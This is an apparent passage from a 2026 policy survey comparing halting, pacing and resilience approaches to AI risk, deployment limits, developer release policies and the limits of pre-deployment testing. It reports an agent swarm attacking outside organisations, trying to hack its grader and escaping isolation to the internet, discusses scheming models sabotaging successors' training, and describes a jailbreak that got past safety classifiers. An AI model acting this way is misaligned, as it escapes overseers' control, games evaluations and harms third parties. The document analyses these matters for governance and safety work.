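The main objection is that someone would cheat without being caught. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic advances behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number of chips the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

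Scher replies that researchers couldn't rely on small experiments alone. Many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and some of the most important advances help only in large training runs, so serious researchers would eventually need clusters that inspectors can find. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and most would stop if the work became a crime. Scher's informal guess is that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

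That guess matters a great deal. If algorithms improved in proportion to the effort, the 4.2 years would stretch to about 42 at 10% of the effort, and to about 420 at 1%. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. One more advance of that size would take about 18 years off the 42, so although the treaty could delay progress by decades, nobody could be sure how many.

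AI systems that do research weaken this reply. The threat of prison does not deter them, people can copy them easily, and the smaller ones run on home computers. Scher expects AI to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty comes into force. Monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers.

Timing is also a problem. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty for a world in which nobody had yet trained a dangerous system. They say that if one existed, or if AI could already automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was already starting to build its successors across the industry. A halt that began now might therefore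 need harsher rules than those in the draft.

Amodei rejects a halt for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a weaker objection to this treaty than to a halt by democracies alone, since China would have to stop too, but it applies in full if China could cheat. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of those benefits.

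They also accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, since as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That seems a fair comparison between a halt and an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't show that a halt is safer for liberty than a regulated slowdown.

The treaty most obviously lacks political support, as its designers acknowledge. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Others have tried the courts. In November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They are using California's laws against unfair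 business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models. Even a complete victory would stop only five American companies, which MIRI estimates might gain about six months.

### The case for pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two days later, Notebookcheck counted 1,293 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the text reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

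The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, without saying when anyone should use it. The Decoder pointed out that the text does not call for a pause and that the signatories disagree with one another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later, defined pacing more exactly as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. On that definition, a halt could count as an extreme form of pacing.

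The employees said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer a slower race, but each gains by speeding ahead if its rival slows down and loses by slowing down if its rival speeds ahead, so both race. If each could verify what the other was doing, it could promise to slow down for only as long as its rival did. This is why the signatories put so much emphasis on tools.

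Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gave two reasons for changing course. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had attacked outside organisations that had nothing to do with their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work.

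The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That is well above the Playbook's threshold for bounded loss of control, so Amodei and Stix and colleagues are worried about the same kind of event. He has three proposals:

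- Every leading company should give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
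- Democratic governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Coordinated capability checkpoints would apply this requirement to every company at the same levels of capability, so none would fall behind its competitors by being careful. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for frontier developers, also relied on evaluations. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that companies should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

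### What the extra time would buy

Pacing lowers the total risk only if people use the time well. Suppose AI makes ten more large jumps in capability, each with a 1% risk of loss of control. The chance of surviving all ten is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, whether they take two years or ten. If slower progress let researchers halve the risk of each jump, the chance would rise to about 95%. But slower progress also means more years of exposure to the systems already in use, so the gain from safer jumps has to outweigh the risk from that added exposure.

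Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger, because these models misbehave in revealing ways. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

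Critics doubt this. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. MIRI's researchers worry that the hardest problems may not show up in weaker models at all. If they are right, a year of studying current systems could make later ones only slightly safer. The case for pacing depends on how much a year of research improves safety, which nobody has yet measured.

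### Who would set the pace

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees so much agreement among rivals as part of the problem. Karpf accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race at the time, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown on Anthropic's proposed terms could protect its lead.

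In reply, Amodei calls for outside checks and laws. In his November essay he proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. He also says, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. In theory, these proposals answer much of Karpf's complaint, but evaluators cannot slow development unless someone acts on what they find.

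By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had also signed an accord, which the White House published on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation, and he welcomed a new hotline through which the US and China can report AI incidents. These measures make it easier to see what companies are doing, but the legal speed limit was still only a proposal.

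Competition law could hinder a private agreement to slow down, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent even a coordinated, verified pause of the kind Anthropic had raised. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Without that support, companies that want to slow down together may have to do so separately, which the prisoner's dilemma makes very hard.

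### The case for resilience

Supporters of halting and pacing both try to control how AI develops. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think too many people focus on this. They observe that the industry's boosters and some of its fiercest critics both assume that sufficiently capable AI will transform society by itself. They call AI transformative too, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast its effects arrive. Hospitals, courts and power companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, which gives people time to adapt.

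The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. The 2026 essay puts more emphasis on defence. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of protections, with alignment as only one part and resilience, now the most neglected part, at the centre.

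They put less weight on prevention because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, with no developer or government controlling every copy. One company's safeguards don't restrict a model that someone else runs without them. But a bank that can detect fraud and restore its records has some protection whichever model is used to attack it.

Jackson (2026) gives a different reason in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a persistent feature of life, and draws on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex technologies when the parts both interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly connected that people have little time to notice and correct an error.

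A power grid could have both. If an AI system reroutes power through a substation whose new software shuts down under sudden load, the region could lose power within seconds, although neither system has malfunctioned. Testing either system alone might not reveal the problem.

Companies are adding AI agents to already complicated systems, and the agents act faster than people can follow. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes the same gap in American critical infrastructure, where adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

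### Competing on what is left after accidents

Jackson also thinks the benefits of resilience can make up for its expense. In Jackson's view, the competition over AI is a marathon, and the winner is whoever accumulates the largest benefits after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Governments often treat it as a sprint won by the first country to build a transformative system, but Jackson sees that sprint as only the start of the marathon.

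A country that adopts advanced AI later could still gain more from it overall. In a simple example, country A starts using advanced AI three years before country B. Each gains 100 units of benefit a year, but A loses 60 of them to AI incidents and B, which has prepared better, loses 40. By $t$ years after A starts, A has accumulated $40t$ and B has accumulated $60(t-3)$. The totals are equal at $t = 9$, and B is ahead after that. If losses from incidents exceed 100 units a year, neither country should have adopted the technology on those terms, and Jackson accepts that the total could turn negative.

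This gives governments and companies a selfish reason to invest in safety, which the other three goals mostly lack. They can also act without waiting for a treaty. Jackson says individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and every level of government can contribute, and points to civil defence and American preparations against terrorism after 2001 as models.

### The disaster that nobody recovers from

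Resilience works only if enough survives to recover. Scher and colleagues call it a noble but insufficient aim because some technologies favour the attacker. An AI-designed biological weapon might be cheap to release and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually succeeds, it may come too late. People could in time protect all important computer systems against AI attacks, but AI would probably be able to break in before they finished. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had thought to prepare for.

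Jackson does not really answer this, and does not mean to. Jackson's argument concerns the many possible futures between abundance and extinction. The incidents it covers would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, but they fall well short of a national catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues reply more directly by questioning how soon such powerful systems will appear. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

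That evidence is stronger against the idea that AI can already replace human researchers than against the idea that AI is speeding them up. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reported. A company can gain a great deal from such help without any AI writing a publishable paper. Kapoor and colleagues call their results a first test and plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. If the gap closes, the case for relying mainly on resilience will weaken considerably.

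### Where the goals part

The four camps disagree about what would count as failure. Suppose an AI system escapes its operators, who contain it with difficulty after it does $2 billion of damage. For Stix and colleagues, this would be bounded loss of control, and perennial suspension would have failed. Jackson would count it as a serious harm to weigh against the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues would regard it as a disaster humanity can survive, which is not the kind their treaty is mainly meant to prevent.

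Perrow's theory poses a problem for perennial suspension. If accidents are inevitable in complex systems, some may eventually be large enough to count as bounded loss of control, and more safeguards could make the systems even more complex. Society could still pursue a more modest version of the goal by trying to prevent all permanent loss of control and keep recoverable cases rare. The Playbook already includes emergency response plans, which would be of little use if prevention always worked.

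The goals can also support one another. A halt would leave today's models running, so their operators would still need to test them, monitor them and limit access to them. Embedded evaluators could help maintain these safeguards and verify a slowdown. Resilience would reduce the harm if any of the other policies failed. But supporters of a halt would give up many of the benefits that Kapoor and colleagues want society to gain, and they would regard pacing as too weak if nobody can yet align a superintelligence.

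The final column of the table gives the belief that would do most damage to each goal if it turned out to be false.

| Goal | What it would hold back | For how long | Who must cooperate | Belief it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perennial suspension | Loss of control, while capable systems may keep running | As long as systems could cause it | Developers, operators and governments wherever such systems run | Safeguards can keep working as systems and their uses change |
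| Halting | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Until people can build it safely, perhaps for decades | The US and China first, then nearly every country | Inspectors can find a secret project before it succeeds |
| Pacing | The speed at which AI becomes more capable | Until safety work catches up at each stage | Leading companies and democratic governments, then China | Extra time makes each new generation of AI much safer |
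| Resilience | The damage that failures cause | Indefinitely | Firms, infrastructure operators and all levels of government | Failures will stay small enough for society to recover |

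## Deployment policy: where, how and for whom a system may run

Perennial suspension lets capable systems keep running, so someone has to decide where they may run, what they may do there and who may use them. Developers first choose whether to release a model, and to whom. Operators, such as hospitals or power companies, then choose what job to give the system and what to connect it to.

### Limiting a system's surroundings

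Most company safety policies set capability thresholds and apply stricter rules once a model can do something dangerous. Stix and colleagues think this approach would be ideal, but that nobody can yet make it work for loss of control. Researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need, including whether it would have to copy itself to survive outside its developer's control. Nobody knows how much of any ability is too much, or how to treat a model that is moderately good at both hacking and deception but passes neither threshold.

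Existing thresholds also measure different things. In 2025 Anthropic set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent was met if a model had already made AI progress substantially faster. A model could meet either threshold without meeting the other, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

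Stix and colleagues propose limiting a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which operators can inspect and change today. For example, a system with no email account can't send email, even if it can write persuasively. They present these limits as a complement to work on capabilities, and want operators to review them at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

An operator who limits affordances still needs a rough upper estimate of what the system can do. Operators are supposed to consider every action that an affordance could enable, and those actions depend on the system's capability. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test with about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how they found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, though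 no one had meant to give them internet access.

### High-stakes settings

Two uses in the same environment can carry very different risks. An AI system that transliterates old documents for an army is far less dangerous than one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm, and if the setting is complex and leaves people little time to respond, so that one failure can set off others. Malfunctions in these settings do more damage, but they are not necessarily more likely.

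They name three examples: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The first two each appear in two of the 12 scenarios they priced. They include AI research because companies and researchers are paying it more attention, and because AI that speeds up AI research might make capabilities grow very rapidly. The list is only a starting point, and even the definition of "critical infrastructure" varies from place to place. For example, the EU's list of highly critical sectors includes space, while the American list includes dams.

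Stix and colleagues say operators should refuse to use AI in a few contexts, whatever the benefits and safeguards, because a single failure could be catastrophic. In all other contexts, they ask operators to weigh benefits against risks. Their one example of a context that calls for refusal, given in a footnote, is direct control of nuclear weapons. The same reasoning would seem to cover an AI system that runs a laboratory for dangerous viruses without supervision. They don't say how to decide which other uses belong in this group. This is a gap because an operator who wants to use AI will usually be able to argue that its own use doesn't belong.

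### A maintenance agent at a power company

Suppose a power company wants an AI agent to handle maintenance requests. The agent would sort fault reports from customers and field crews by urgency, look up the equipment and arrange repairs.

An agent that schedules repairs for a power company works in critical infrastructure, though its task looks like office work. Whether this use is high-stakes depends on how a mistake could spread. Crews have to switch off some lines before they can work on them. If two lines back each other up and the agent schedules repairs to both on the same afternoon, it could cause a blackout without operating any switches itself. The company might therefore give the agent only jobs that leave every line running, such as repairs to streetlights and meters.

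Next the company reviews the connections its software supplier offers. The agent needs the request inbox, the equipment records, the crew calendar and email. It doesn't need the web, a tool for running code or a link to the grid's control room. Finally, the company decides what the agent may do with the four connections it keeps.

| Limit | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Context:** only jobs that leave every line running | Blackouts caused by a bad repair schedule | Help with the most complicated scheduling |
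| **Affordance:** no link to the control room | Any direct way to operate switches | The agent can't match a customer's report to a live alarm |
| **Affordance:** no web access or code tool | The easiest ways to attack other computers or obtain outside resources | Staff have to supply manuals and do some calculations themselves |
| **Permission:** read equipment records without editing them | Erased or falsified fault histories | Staff have to enter each completed repair |
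| **Permission:** email only the person who reported the fault | Messages to other staff asking for more access | Staff have to contact suppliers and other departments |
| **Permission:** propose bookings for a dispatcher to confirm | Crews sent out on the agent's decision alone | A dispatcher's time |

Having a dispatcher check every booking can take a lot of time. If 400 requests arrive each day and each check takes two minutes, the checks take more than 13 hours. If the agent could book the simplest 80% by itself, they would take less than three. The company might reasonably allow this for streetlights, where a mistake wastes a trip, and still require a dispatcher's approval for damaged equipment that could hurt someone. The remaining checks might also improve, because a person who approves 400 bookings a day will probably stop reading them.

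How the company enforces each permission matters. Giving the system a read-only account protects the records much better than telling it not to edit them, as the wiped production database shows.

These limits still leave the danger that the agent will rank a sparking cable below a broken streetlight, and the company can't remove it without taking away the job it bought the agent to do. The same is true of more ambitious uses. An AI system that balances a power grid is useful because it can act on the grid, so limits alone can make it much safer only by making it much less useful.

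### When developers hold a model back

A power company can limit only the systems it uses. Whether a model reaches any user depends on its developer. Three leading developers publish voluntary policies on this: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). All three rely on capability thresholds, despite the problems Stix and colleagues describe.

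| Company | What triggers a delay | Who decides | Main changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace its whole research staff, or automation that doubles the pace of AI progress, but only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Weaker: no general promise to hold back alone. Stronger: regular public Risk Reports, some with outside review |
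| Google DeepMind | A model that reaches a listed capability level while the remaining risk is unacceptable | An "appropriate governance function" inside the company | Stronger: earlier tracking of some risks and tighter security against misuse |
| OpenAI | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards delays release. "Critical" capability without them also halts development | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Weaker: persuasion and self-replication no longer have binding thresholds. Stronger: a separate threshold for AI that improves AI |

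Anthropic has changed its policy the most. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that rule with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

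Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. People might well want a delay in that case, but Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy does say that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

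Google DeepMind added a loss-of-control threshold to its framework in April 2026. It applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is close to what the Playbook calls a state of vulnerability. Above the threshold, the company periodically assesses the risk from misalignment and allows release only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. But the framework also lets the company accept weaker protection of a model's parameters if it thinks the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, and the company could never recall a model whose parameters it had published.

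### A test of OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI is the first of the three to apply its highest threshold to a real model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

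OpenAI did delay Astra, and says that doing so greatly set back its research. But the agents' escape in July was another reason for the delay, so nobody can tell how long the threshold alone would have held Astra back. The framework also requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether the rule applies as soon as the company suspects a Critical capability or only after it confirms one.

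In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI still described the revision as future work. The company therefore seems to have decided what Critical safeguards should look like, built them and approved them within a few weeks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the 2025 version for saying little about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. There is also a dispute about who does the assessing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

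### The argument from competitors' models

All three companies allow themselves to consider what their competitors have released. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

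This makes some sense for misuse. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so a second model with the same abilities may add little danger. It makes less sense for misalignment, because each system that runs can fail in its own way. Suppose each of five systems has an independent 1% chance of causing loss of control in a year. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

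With four systems it is about 3.9%, so the fifth adds almost as much risk as the first did.

Google DeepMind partly recognises this difference. Its framework counts other companies' models as a reason to accept a release that risks misuse, but doesn't list them among the factors for judging one that risks misalignment. OpenAI's clause makes no such distinction and applies to self-improving AI as well as to weapons and hacking.

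### Who judges that a risk is acceptable

The EU's Code of Practice turns a similar judgement into a commitment. Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the Code may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them to an acceptable level, and if necessary restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market. But the company writes the criteria and makes the determination itself.

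The Code therefore requires each company to set criteria and keep to them, but largely leaves the company to decide what they should be. When OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, it described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Written criteria still have some value, because a regulator or an employee can compare them with what the company does, but they offer little protection against a company that sets them too low.

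The US government has even less formal power over releases. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI says its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory approval before release, as Perez points out. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but did so under protest and as part of voluntary agreements.

### One model, two releases

A developer can also release the same model on different terms to different people. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests and answers for signs of danger. According to Perez, the classifiers diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker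 model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set its classifiers for hacking requests. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which a defender might also make. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it blocks a much wider range of these for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

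Suppose, for illustration, that users send a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are harmful. A narrow margin might miss 5% of the harmful requests and block 1% of the harmless ones, while a wide margin might miss only 1% of the harmful requests but block 5% of the harmless ones. The wide margin would then stop 40 more harmful requests and block about 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if one harmful answer might help someone attack a hospital, especially since most of the users affected would still get an answer from the weaker model.

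The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only the probably harmless requests in the margin, and nothing dangerous. Anthropic says this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including weaker ones, could write the same code. The US government took the bypass more seriously, and after a government order, Anthropic withdrew both models for more than two weeks. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine programming.

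The two-tier release was mainly a defence against misuse. It restricted who could use the model's most dangerous abilities, but a model can still malfunction when its users are trustworthy. Perez notes that the organisations with Mythos 5 included infrastructure providers. In the Playbook's terms, the version with fewer safeguards went to some of the settings where a malfunction could do the most damage. Those organisations would need to limit the model's affordances and permissions themselves, as the power company did with its maintenance agent.

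OpenAI dealt with this problem more directly when it released Astra. It also limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers at first, but it added monitors for every user that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. The company warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, particularly long ones.

### Models that nobody has released

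A release rule has no effect on a model that its developer uses only internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will run inside AI companies first, and that some may never be released. These systems may have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to sensitive resources. Companies also have a strong reason to use them for AI research, where they can help build their successors.

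The main danger they describe is a scheming system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a system to write training code or do safety research, the system could gather resources and influence later models without anyone noticing. A public chatbot with the same hidden goals would have far fewer opportunities to do either.

Other industries don't wait for a product to reach the market. Stix and colleagues found that rules on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides also restrict access and use during research. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the US and the EU, and found that most could be read as covering internal use, because "deploy" need not mean "sell" or "publish". But a possible reading of a law is much weaker than a clear duty. They recommended that companies:

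- extend their safety policies to internal use, and test for scheming before it begins
- decide who may use each internal system, and for what
- set up a team and a board to oversee internal use
- share key safety information with selected staff and government agencies
- prepare emergency plans with governments

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have rules for some internal deployment, although a paper from April 2025 described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. Anthropic includes some internal models in its Risk Reports, and must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that one poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. Google DeepMind requires internal approval for high-risk internal uses of models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control. It doesn't require this for the risk that staff might misuse a model,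 because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient.

No release rule could have stopped the OpenAI agents that escaped in July, because they were taking part in an internal test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every internal run in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

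A model can be dangerous even if it is used only inside the company that developed it. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by misaligned systems will come mainly from those used heavily inside AI companies. Such systems could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence that people use to judge their safety.

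Withholding the strongest models from release would protect the public from misuse, but it could increase the risk of loss of control if the developer then used them mainly for AI research, one of the Playbook's three high-stakes contexts. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons would still need to restrict the model's internal use, for example by preventing it from changing its own monitoring software or approving its successor's training data. These restrictions would slow the work the company most wants the model to do.

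## What pre-deployment testing can and cannot show

Every release rule in the companies' policies depends on pre-deployment testing, which checks a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before it goes into use. A test works as a gate only if a bad result can stop the release. Someone also has to define a bad result in advance, because a company that sets the threshold after seeing the score can always choose one that its model passes.

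Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend testing for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds set in advance, wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want people to remain able to roll back or shut down a system after release. That seems wise, since even strict testing will let some dangerous systems through.

Pre-deployment testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it plainly has the ability to do so. If it tries a hundred times and fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, described the task badly or stopped too soon. Failed attempts make it more likely that the ability is absent, but how much more likely depends on how hard the testers looked and how closely the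 test resembled real use.

### Three kinds of test

| Kind of test | Question | If testers find a problem | If they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Can the model do something dangerous when it tries? | The model has the ability, so its developer needs safeguards against it | These testers couldn't draw the ability out with these tools |
| **Behaviour** | Does the model do dangerous things that nobody asked for? | It will do so in at least one setting | It rarely or never does so in the settings tested |
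| **Safeguards** | Can anyone get past the protections? | The protections have a hole, which the developer can try to close | These attackers found no way through in the time they had |

Capability tests are very reassuring when they show that a model falls far short of a dangerous ability. A model that can't write a working program is unlikely to hack a power grid, however bad its goals or weak its safeguards. But once a company suspects that a model has a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking, it has to justify release with tests of the model's behaviour and safeguards, and passing those tests is less reassuring.

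Fable 5 is an example of how strong safeguards can still be bypassed. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Yet the government learned of a way round the original ones three days after release. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. At the end of June, nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour in Fable 5, but expert testers were still looking.

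Test results for safeguards also go out of date. The US standards agency NIST says security tests must keep changing because attackers keep inventing new attacks and tailoring them to particular defences. A model that resisted last year's attacks may still be vulnerable to newer ones.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and testers try it $n$ times, with each test independent of the others. By the same arithmetic as for a run of safe years, the chance that they see no failures is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty. That rate solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

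$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 10,000 clean tests, it could still fail 3 times in every 10,000 uses, which is 300 failures a day if people use it a million times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't rule out 300 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at a million uses a day |
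|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

In practice, testers work near the top of this table. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a company that tests unreleased models for leading developers. The company typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, divided among several models.

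Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software, where the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could establish such a rate by testing. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than a century. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will survive another thousand is only about one half.

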